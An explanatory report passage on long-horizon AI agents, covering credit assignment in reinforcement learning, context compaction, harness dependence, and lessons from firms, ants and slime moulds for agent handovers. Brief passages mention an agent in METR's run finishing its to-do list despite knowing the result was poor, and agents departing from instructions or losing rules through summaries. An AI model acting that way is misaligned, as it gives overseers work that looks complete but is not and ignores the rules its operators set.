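Suppose two of eight attempts at the library migration succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success scores about 1.73 and each failure −0.58. GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same score, according to *GraphHCA* (2026). If a successful agent broke a public function and later repaired it, training would encourage both actions. Training would also discourage all 200 decisions in a failed attempt, even if 199 of them were good.

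The model also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, because all the rewards are equal. If it succeeds 1% of the time, this happens in 92% of groups of eight attempts. The model therefore learns very little from tasks far beyond its current ability, which fits Chen and colleagues' observation that a single final reward becomes less informative as tasks get longer.

### Giving credit to individual steps

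Researchers have tried to give each step its own credit. GraphHCA uses the chance V of eventual success from each situation:

credit for a step = ln V(after) − ln V(before)

If finding a hidden dependency raised the migration's chance of success from 20% to 40%, that step would receive a credit of 0.69. If renaming a public function then lowered the chance from 40% to 10%, that step would receive a credit of −1.39. Over a successful attempt, the intermediate values cancel and the credits add up to −ln V(start), so the total is larger for a task that seemed less likely to succeed at the start.

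Those chances are hard to estimate. *VICT* (2026) describes methods that compare different actions taken from the same situation, and others that return to a shared point and try several continuations. Its own method gives an action extra credit only if observable evidence links that action to something the final check verified. In the migration, such an action could be the edit that made a particular test pass.

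Step-level estimates are noisy because the outcome also depends on what happens afterwards. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the estimate more weight when the chosen action explains more of the variation in results. For example, if the action explains a quarter of the variation, the estimate gets a weight of about a quarter. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) balances step-level and whole-attempt credit based on how improbable the model's own response was.

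Both methods outperformed the alternatives in tests on simulated household and shopping tasks, but those tasks are much shorter than a project lasting days. The second method also used only models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

### Learning to manage context

Newer models make better use of the same memory tools. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports BrowseComp results for three models with the same compaction set-up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%.

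The later models may also be better at searching, so the scores alone don't isolate context management. Sonnet's failure to benefit from a larger budget is more specific evidence, because it suggests the model could not make good use of the extra work that compaction allowed.

Anthropic also compared the notes that models kept while playing Pokémon. After 14,000 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still in the second town and had 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had earned three of the game's badges and had ten organised files and a list of lessons from its failures. Both models could write files, but only the later model's notes were much use for deciding what to do next.

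### Learning a particular harness

Some of what a model learns depends on the harness it trained in. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested a 30-billion-parameter model that the company Nebius had trained on recorded runs from the OpenHands harness. The table shows the percentage of problems that this model and the original model solved on the software benchmark that Liu and Han used.

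| Harness | Original model | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, used in training | 25.2 | 49.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Code | 26.8 | 46.0 | 19.2 |
| OpenCode | 27.6 | 35.8 | 8.2 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 14.0 | 20.4 | 6.4 |

Training helped the model in every harness, so it had learned some general skill, but about three quarters of the gain disappeared in mini-SWE-agent. Another model's score in OpenCode fell from 18.4% to 8.4% after training because OpenCode could not read most of its tool requests.

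Thangarajah and colleagues suspect that models mainly learn a harness's planning conventions, such as when to stop exploring and start editing. Asking two of the trained models to plan before starting raised their scores by only about two points, so these conventions are unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, training a model on 576 successful Claude Code attempts that included explicit plans also improved its results in other harnesses.

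Their claim that untrained models vary far less between harnesses is true when the variation is measured in percentage points. However, one untrained model still scored 29% in OpenHands but only 8% in mini-SWE-agent, so training did not create all of the sensitivity to the harness.

### Training the model and harness together

If each part affects how useful the other is, developers might improve both together. *Co-Harness* (2026) describes the ideal as finding the model weights θ and harness design φ that together give the highest average reward R:

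maximise the average of R(task; θ, φ)

Solving this directly is impractical because testing each harness requires complete attempts at the tasks, and changing the model also changes which harness edits are worth making. Co-Harness therefore alternates between improving the harness while the model stays fixed and training the model in the new harness. *HarnessX* (2026) argues that training in a fixed harness eventually reaches a limit, because the model won't use a new ability if the harness provides no tool or information that calls for it.

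Alternating between optimising the harness and training the model can leave the two mismatched. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) finds that a harness optimised for one model becomes tied to how that model plans and acts, which later training can change. *VACE* (2026) tests each harness change on the current model before keeping it. *JoMoHa* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train both the model that does the task and another that writes the harness code.

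Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could gain a lasting advantage by training Claude inside Claude Code while adapting Claude Code to Claude. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one of their benchmarks, which involves reproducing published research. But METR found no advantage from using Claude Code with Opus 4.5, and Liu and Han found at most a small one with Opus 5.5. On Liu and Han's larger set of tasks, Claude Code led the other harnesses by about two points, with a plausible range of roughly zero to four.

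### Whether stronger models need less harness

Harnesses can greatly improve small models. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), other models built harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, raising its average accuracy from 48.8% to 76.3%. With the best of these harnesses, it outperformed the larger GPT-5.4 without a harness on all four benchmarks. Brilliantov and colleagues found that a specialised harness averaged higher than their simple session only with the smaller Gemma 4 31B, and even then the uncertainty ranges for medals overlapped. They suggest that training for programming agents now provides much of what harness designers used to add.

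Starace's results are a partial exception. Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. On GAIA's easier questions, the gap between the best and worst harness shrank from 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions there was no steady decline, with gaps of 26, 22 and 28 points. The difference in tools makes this result harder to interpret, and Starace ran the models with reasoning switched off, which may have made a planning harness more useful.

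Whether a harness appears to help weaker or stronger models more also depends on the measure. Suppose a harness raises a weak model's success rate from 20% to 40% and a strong model's from 80% to 90%. The weak model gains twice as many points, but the harness removes half of the strong model's failures and only a quarter of the weak one's. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) found that different measures gave different trends for models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. Using a larger model did not make up for a bad harness at any size tested.

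An Anthropic engineer's experience of building applications suggests that stronger models need different help from a harness. With Opus 4.5, the full harness cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, but it produced a working game, while the single agent's game did not respond to the controls. The engineer tried drastically simplifying the harness, but the results got worse, so the engineer then removed one part at a time. With Opus 4.6, the agent no longer needed the harness to divide its work into short stages. It still benefited from a separate planner, without which it built applications with fewer features. A separate checker helped only with work at the limit of the model's ability. These findings are one engineer's judgements from a few projects, not the results of a controlled experiment.

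In the library migration, a stronger model might convert all sixty files without being told to take them one at a time, but it would still need the harness to supply the team's rule.

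## How firms and swarms outlast their members

A skilled new employee, like a strong model, can do the work but doesn't know the company's rules until someone supplies them. Firms face this problem constantly, yet many stay in the same business for longer than any employee's career. Some ant colonies last for decades, although their workers live for about a year. Firms mostly write things down and train newcomers, while ants often change their surroundings in ways that affect what other ants do next.

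### Where a firm keeps its memory

In an influential 1991 account, Walsh and Ungson defined organisational memory as information from an organisation's past that it can use in present decisions. *How do organizations remember?* (Fiedler and Welpe, 2010) lists the five places where Walsh and Ungson thought firms keep this information. The examples below are set in an imaginary company that owns the date-handling library.

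| Store | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | What people recall of past events | An engineer remembers why an earlier migration failed |
| Culture | Shared ways of seeing problems | Staff regard breaking a customer's program as a serious failure |
| Transformations | The logic that turns inputs into outputs | New code goes through the same review before every release |
| Structure | Roles that reflect what the firm knows about its environment | One person approves all changes to the public interface |
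| Ecology | The physical layout of the workplace | Support staff sit near the developers and pass on complaints |

When an employee leaves, the firm loses only the first of these stores. Scholars disagree about whether "memory" is more than a metaphor here, but the stored information affects later decisions either way.

Written records are useful only if people can find them. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry *corporate memory* cites the historian JoAnne Yates on vertical filing systems, which companies organised by intended use instead of by origin and date. This let the files supplement or replace what individuals remembered. For example, a clerk handling a complaint could pull out one customer's file without searching every letter from March. The entry also counts the stories behind decisions as part of corporate memory, and these often exist only in people's heads.

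Fiedler and Welpe surveyed 122 people at firms with several units, mainly in consulting, finance, and the car and electrical industries. Firms with more standardised procedures had better organisational memory, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much knowledge the firms wrote down. Standard procedures may therefore help mainly because they make people document their work, though a survey can't establish which came first.

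### Routines, roles, budgets and audits

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Nelson and Winter argued that firms remember largely by doing. Their central concept is the routine, a regular pattern of behaviour such as how a firm orders parts or releases software. Each person needs to know only their own part and the signal to begin it, so the firm can carry out a routine that nobody could describe in full. Nelson and Winter also saw routines as settlements between people with different interests. If developers and support staff have agreed who decides on interface changes, they don't have to argue about it at every release.

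Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, point out that routines preserve the lessons of experience but not the experience itself. A newcomer can follow a rule that every payment needs two signatures without having heard of the fraud that led to it. This saves time, but the newcomer can't tell when the reason for the rule no longer applies.

Aircraft production provides some of the best evidence that a firm can learn beyond what its individual workers learn. Labour costs per airframe fell as manufacturers built more of them, roughly according to:

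Cₙ = C₁ × n^(−a)

Here C₁ is the cost of the first airframe, Cₙ the cost of the nth, and a sets the speed of learning. If each doubling of output cuts the cost by 20%, then a is about 0.32 and the hundredth airframe costs 23% as much as the first. Levitt and March report that in most studies of such curves, the firm's total past output had a larger effect than the experience of individual workers. Some of the learning must therefore have been in the tools, procedures and organisation of the work.

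Roles, budgets and audits help keep a firm's routines directed at a purpose. A role attaches a duty to a position, so the duty passes to whoever takes the job next. A budget sets aside money for stated uses, and a manager who wants to spend it on something else has to ask for permission. An audit compares the firm's records with independent evidence, such as a count of the goods in a warehouse.

These controls work only if people use them. Levitt and March give the example of firms that estimate the returns on an investment in advance but never compare them with the actual returns. Such a firm has records of what it expected and what happened, but it learns nothing from the difference.

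Firms also lose knowledge. According to Levitt and March, routines are at risk when many newcomers arrive at once, when newcomers bring strong professional norms, or when the firm's control is weak, for example across long distances. Even knowledge that survives may be hard to retrieve. People most easily recall routines that they use often, have used recently or associate with their own department. The simulated townspeople in *Generative Agents* used a similar score to rank memories. *Understanding Organizational Memory* cites a cautious claim by Argote, Beckman and Epple that good use of organisational memory can protect a firm from some of the harm of losing staff.

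### Replacing the members one by one

Psychologists have studied turnover in the laboratory by replacing the members of a small group one at a time and counting each replacement as a generation. Jacobs and Campbell (1961) used an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room appears to move a few centimetres. The first groups were mostly the experimenters' confederates, who publicly gave greatly exaggerated estimates of the movement, and the real participants went along with them.

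The researchers then replaced the confederates, and later the original participants, with people who knew nothing of the plan. Mesoudi and Whiten (2008), in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*, report that significant traces of the exaggeration lasted about four or five generations after the last confederate left, before estimates returned to the level of groups that had never had confederates. The false belief outlasted everyone who had deliberately promoted it, but social pressure alone could not sustain it.

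A simple model shows why such a belief fades. If each newcomer adopts a share c of the previous person's exaggeration, c^g of the original exaggeration remains after g handovers. When newcomers adopt 80%, 33% is left after five handovers, but at 99% it takes 69 handovers to lose half. This is the same as the step formula, with copying accuracy in place of accuracy per step. Real groups are more complicated because a newcomer hears several people at once.

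Later experiments changed what groups passed on or how they passed it on. In 1977, Lynne Zucker repeated the illusion experiment with instructions that emphasised membership of an organisation, and newcomers copied the exaggerated estimates significantly more faithfully. Weick and Gilfillan (1971) gave groups a strategy for solving a task. The groups faithfully passed on an effective strategy over multiple generations but quickly abandoned a more complicated alternative, according to Caldwell and Eve's *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution* (2014). Jacobs and Campbell's norm, by contrast, had no practical use, so only conformity supported it.

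However, a practice can last even when a better one is available. Caldwell and Eve asked people, in chains of five, to build tall towers from spaghetti and modelling clay. Each builder saw photographs of the two previous towers. At the start of a chain, the photographs showed towers that the experimenters had built in one of two designs, a cube-like frame or a tripod.

In half the chains, the researchers falsely told builders that their tower would undergo structural tests before it was measured, which made the payment harder to predict. The third, fourth and fifth builders in these chains had never seen the original towers, but they still copied features of the original design more than chance would explain. Builders at that stage in the other chains showed no such tendency.

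Builders copied both designs about equally, although chains that began with the tripod produced taller towers. Under the threat of tests, the later builders' towers averaged 49 cm in the tripod chains and 37 cm in the cube chains. The worse design survived because people thought experimenting was risky. *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* shows experimentally that people can also keep up burdensome, ineffective practices simply because they find them appealing. A routine's age is therefore weak evidence that it works.

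### What newcomers learn from advice

In *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties*, Baum, Richerson and colleagues tested whether a group could pass on a good choice that individuals would struggle to work out alone. Groups of four chose between anagrams on red and blue cards. Solving a red one earned every member 10 cents. Solving a blue one earned them 25 cents each, but the group then had to wait before choosing again. Every 12 minutes, a newcomer replaced the longest-serving member, for 10 to 15 generations.

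The groups took about a minute to solve an anagram, so the length of the wait determined which colour paid better. The table shows what each member would earn in 12 minutes at that speed, and what the six groups in each condition did.

| Wait after a blue card | Only red cards | Only blue cards | What the groups chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $1.20 | $1.50 | A weak preference for blue, with much fluctuation |
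| 2 minutes | $1.20 | $1.00 | Mostly red, but with large shifts to blue in two sessions |
| 3 minutes | $1.20 | $0.75 | A strong preference for red in every group by the fourth generation |

Solving times varied, so members could easily misjudge the payoffs. They discussed the choice and advised each newcomer, sometimes giving accurate explanations, sometimes false ones and sometimes just an instruction. The group's preference survived the departure of all its founders when one colour was clearly better, but it was much less stable when the difference was small.

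Advice can also work better than a record of past actions. Mesoudi and Whiten describe a 2003 experiment by Schotter and Sopher in which pairs of players chose between two options. They earned nothing unless they chose the same one, and each option paid a different player more. Some pairs received advice from the previous pair on what to choose and why. Others saw only the choices and earnings of all earlier pairs. Advice produced long periods in which both players agreed, whereas the history alone led to constant fluctuation. This suggests that an agent handing over a task should add a recommendation and its reasons to the log of past actions, although the experiment did not test handovers of long projects.

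Advice degrades too if people pass it on from memory. In the 1930s, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people read a text and recall it for the next person, who did the same. The texts shrank until only the gist remained. English participants also removed or replaced supernatural events that made no sense to them in Native American folk tales. Later studies have mostly confirmed this drift towards what people already know, though a story with a few surprising elements can survive better than an ordinary one.

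The Governance Decay experiment showed that compaction has a similar weakness with an organisation's own rules. The causes may differ, but both processes put unusual local details at risk. Firms reduce this risk by keeping the original contract or rule book for each newcomer to read.

### When the rules replace the purpose

A routine can survive turnover and outlast its purpose. Sociologists call this goal displacement, where an organisation's means of reaching its goal become the goal in practice. Unlike the loss of a norm in Jacobs and Campbell's experiment, goal displacement can occur even when members follow their instructions exactly.

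Robert Michels described one cause in *Political Parties* (1911), a study of European socialist parties. To win power for the workers, a party needs full-time officials, offices and funds. The officials depend on the party for their income and status, so they may avoid action that could endanger the party. Preserving the party gradually takes priority over the change it was meant to bring about.

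Robert Merton described another cause in 1940. Bureaucracies train people to follow rules reliably, and people can come to value the rule more than its purpose. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. US officials refused him citizenship because the expedition, though American, had interrupted his required five years of continuous residence.

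Levitt and March cite a point from Merton that helps explain how this can happen without any selfish motive. Staff use specific, low-level routines every day, so they recall these more easily than the general routine to which they belong. An official who checks residence dates hundreds of times a year may rarely have to think about why the country has a residence requirement.

An organisation can also lower its standards without deciding to. Levitt and March note that theories commonly assume firms set their targets partly by past results. Suppose a support team aims to resolve 100 cases a week but consistently resolves 90, and each new target is the average of the last target and the last result. The target falls to 95, then 92.5, and after five rounds it is 90.3. The shortfall has almost vanished, though the team's work hasn't improved. Keeping a fixed copy of the original target would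 reveal the change.

*Uninhibited Institutionalisms* describes how the sociologist Philip Selznick and others studied organisations that took on values of their own and often ended up far from their original purpose. Sheldon Messinger, for example, studied the Townsend movement, which campaigned for old-age pensions in the United States. As its cause declined, it turned increasingly to social events and selling products to keep itself going.

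A deliberate change of goal is different. The American charity now called the March of Dimes was founded to fight polio. After effective vaccines arrived, its leaders openly adopted the fight against birth defects as a new cause in 1958. They did this partly to keep the organisation going, but donors could see the new goal and decide whether to support it.

### How ants choose a branch

Many ant species coordinate without a written goal through stigmergy, in which work leaves traces in the environment that guide further work. The biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term in 1959. An ant that lays a chemical trail can direct another ant without meeting it, and the route can outlast the ant that laid it. *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments* (Reid, Latty and colleagues, 2012) describes a network of such trails as the whole colony's external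 memory.

Jean-Louis Deneubourg, Simon Goss and their colleagues studied trails around 1990 by connecting a nest of Argentine ants to food with a bridge that split into two branches. When the branches were equally long, the ants first used both, but most of the traffic soon settled on one of them. The researchers described an ant's probability of taking branch A as:

P(A) = (k + A)ⁿ / [ (k + A)ⁿ + (k + B)ⁿ ]

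A and B are the numbers of ants that have already used each branch, used as a stand-in for the strength of each trail. The number k represents how attractive an unmarked branch is, and n sets how strongly ants respond to a difference between the trails. Values of about 20 for k and 2 for n fitted the experiments well.

If 10 ants have used branch A and 5 have used branch B, the next ant has a 59% chance of taking A. If the counts are 100 and 50, the ratio is the same but the chance rises to 75%. A small chance difference early on can therefore grow into a firm preference without any ant comparing the branches.

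When one branch was twice as long as the other, the ants usually settled on the shorter one. Ants on the short branch arrive and return sooner, so its trail builds up first and the next ants are more likely to follow it. The colony finds the shorter route without any single ant having to measure the difference in timing.

The same feedback can trap a colony. When the researchers offered only the long branch at first and added the short one after half an hour, the ants mostly kept to the long branch. If 500 ants have already used the long branch, the next ant has only a 0.15% chance of trying the new one under the formula. Levitt and March describe a similar "competency trap" in firms, which may stick with an inferior procedure because they have more practice with it.

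### How evaporation sets the length of memory

A trail that never faded would preserve every old mistake. Models of ant trails therefore include evaporation. If τ is the strength of the trail, ρ the share that evaporates each minute and Δ the amount that ants add, then:

τ(next minute) = (1 − ρ) × τ(now) + Δ

If each minute ants add a constant amount Δ of pheromone to a trail and a fraction ρ evaporates, the trail levels off at Δ/ρ, where the ants add as much as evaporates. Once they stop adding to it, half the pheromone is gone after ln(0.5)/ln(1 − ρ) minutes.

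Suppose five ants a minute mark a branch that leads to food, each adding one unit, while the other branch is unmarked. When the food runs out, they stop marking. The table combines the two formulas, with k = 20 and n = 2.

| | 1% evaporates per minute | 10% evaporates per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for an unused trail to lose half its strength | 69 minutes | 6.6 minutes |
| Strength while the food lasts | 500 | 50 |
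| Ants choosing the marked branch while the food lasts | 99.9% | 92% |
| Ants choosing it an hour after the food runs out | 99.5% | 50% |
| Time until only 60% choose it | 7.8 hours | 23 minutes |

With slow pheromone evaporation, nearly all the ants still go to the empty site an hour after the food runs out. With fast evaporation, they have no preference by then, but 8% of them take the wrong branch even while there is food. Fast evaporation would also erase a good route if traffic stopped for an hour. The best rate therefore depends on how long food usually lasts and how often traffic stops.

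Some ants use chemical marks that fade at different rates. Pharaoh's ants, for example, can detect both long-lasting trails and marks that fade within minutes. An agent's notes also need different lifetimes. A note that a server is temporarily down should expire within hours, but a standing rule should last until someone changes it.

### A slime mould's record of where it has been

Reid and colleagues tested what happens when an organism can no longer use the marks it leaves. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single large cell with no brain or nerves, and it leaves a layer of slime wherever it crawls. Given two routes to identical food, one with slime and one without, 39 of 40 slime moulds took the clean route. When both routes had slime, they showed no preference.

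In the main experiment, the researchers placed a U-shaped barrier between the slime mould and a source of glucose. The glucose spread through the gel under the barrier and drew the slime mould into the dead end. To escape, it had to move away from the direction of strongest attraction. In half the dishes, they used gel that other slime moulds had already covered with slime, so that a new trail did not stand out.

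With a barrier in place, 23 of 24 slime moulds on clean gel reached the glucose within 120 hours. On slime-covered gel, only 8 of 24 did, and they spent almost ten times as long on ground they had already explored. The moulds moved equally fast on both surfaces. Without the barrier, nearly all of them reached the glucose, in about the same time on either surface, so the slime had not hidden the glucose or slowed them down.

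The slime moulds on covered gel still laid down a trail, but the trail carried no information because everything around it looked the same. A record helps only if it separates what has happened from what has not. A progress file that marks all sixty library files "in progress" would be just as useless to the next agent session.

The slime mould's marks also differ from an ant's food trail because they repel rather than attract. In *Amoeboid organism uses extracellular secretions to make smart foraging decisions*, Reid, Beekman and colleagues found that slime moulds avoid food patches they have already exploited. Agents can likewise use a record of failed attempts to avoid repeating them. The slime mould goes back over marked ground when it has no other choice, and it is also sensible for an agent to retry a failed approach when no others are left.

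### Colonies that are older than their workers

Behaviour can also last without a trail. The biologist Deborah Gordon has studied harvester ant colonies in the Arizona desert since the 1980s. A colony can live for twenty years or more, while its workers live for about a year. In some experiments, Gordon put toothpicks near the nest entrance, and maintenance workers had to clear them away. This also changed how many ants foraged, even though the toothpicks did not get in the foragers' way.

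When Gordon repeated such disturbances, colonies aged five years or more responded more consistently than colonies aged about two. The workers in old colonies were no older than those in young colonies, so their own experience could not explain the difference. Gordon attributes it to the larger size of older colonies, which changes how often ants meet. A forager is more likely to leave the nest when it meets other foragers returning with food, and these meetings may occur at a steadier rate in a large colony. The colony's behaviour thus depends on its size and on simple responses that every new worker inherits, not on a stored record of earlier disturbances.

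A harvester ant colony outlives its workers, but it depends on a single queen, who founds it and produces workers throughout its life. The colony dies out after she dies.

Other ants pass on what they have learned through overlap between generations, which is more like an apprenticeship than a written record. Red wood ants use the same routes to the same trees year after year. The Finnish biologist Rainer Rosengren found that in spring, after the winter pause, old ants go out along their usual trails with young ones. The old ants soon die, and the young ones keep to the route.

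### Matching firms and swarms to agents

Most of these mechanisms have a counterpart in an agent, though none of the experiments on people, ants or slime moulds tested one.

| In a firm or swarm | In an agent | An important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Written record | Progress file or database | Staff can ask a colleague what a record means, while a new session may have only the file |
| Role | Prompt or assignment | An employee grows into a role, while a model reads its role afresh in every call |
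| Routine | Saved skill or fixed procedure in the harness | Staff adapt a routine using knowledge that nobody wrote down |
| Budget | Limit on steps, tokens or permissions | Managers can negotiate or overspend, while code can enforce a limit exactly |
| Audit | Independent test or checking agent | A checking model may share the working model's blind spots |
| Trail | Shared workspace, such as a code repository | Ants inherit their response to a trail, while an agent may need instructions to interpret the workspace |
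| Evaporation | Expiry dates for notes | Chemicals fade by themselves, while someone must decide which notes expire |

Agents differ from firms most in turnover. In Baum and colleagues' experiment, each newcomer joined three people who knew the task. An agent session that starts with a fresh context is more like a firm whose entire staff left overnight, an extreme case of what Levitt and March warned about, many newcomers arriving at once. The files have to contain everything an experienced colleague would have mentioned in passing. A harness could create some overlap by keeping the old session available to answer questions until the new one finishes its first piece of work.

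In another respect, turnover disrupts an agent less than a firm. If the new session runs the same model, it has the same general skills and habits as the old one, so the notes don't need to teach it to program. But it also has the same weaknesses, and may repeat the old session's wrong assumption about a strange function name that a new employee might ask about.

People also have tacit knowledge, which they can use but not fully state. Levitt and March note that craft-based organisations rely on it more than bureaucracies do. An experienced developer may sense that a change will annoy customers without knowing of any rule against it. A model has absorbed much general knowledge of this kind in training, but not the part that comes from years at one company, and summaries and files can't preserve that part if nobody has put it into words.

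Employees' own interests work both for and against the firm's purpose. Michels's officials protected their party because they lived off it. An agent converting a library has no salary to protect, so this cause of goal displacement has no direct counterpart in agents, though values from training can lead an agent to depart from its instructions. Merton's cause applies to agents more easily because it needs no self-interest. In METR's run, for example, an agent finished its to-do list despite knowing that the result was poor. Employees' interests also lead them to complain, refuse or resign when an organisation goes wrong. A firm that replaced them with agents would lose some of these warnings unless it built other checks.

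A swarm's goal, unlike an AI agent's, is built into its members. An ant trail stores the way to food, but ants seek food and follow trails because they evolved to. An outsider can't tell a colony to stop collecting seeds or to collect them only from one side of a road, and can only change the surroundings, for instance by blocking a path. An agent's goal is usually text that its operator can rewrite. This makes the agent easier to redirect, but it also means the goal can be lost in a bad summary.

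A shared workspace therefore preserves some parts of a goal much better than others. In the library migration, each unconverted file shows agents what work remains, much like a trail, but nothing in the workspace shows the interface rule unless the team adds a test for it. Even then, an agent that finds the test failing needs written instructions to restore the function.
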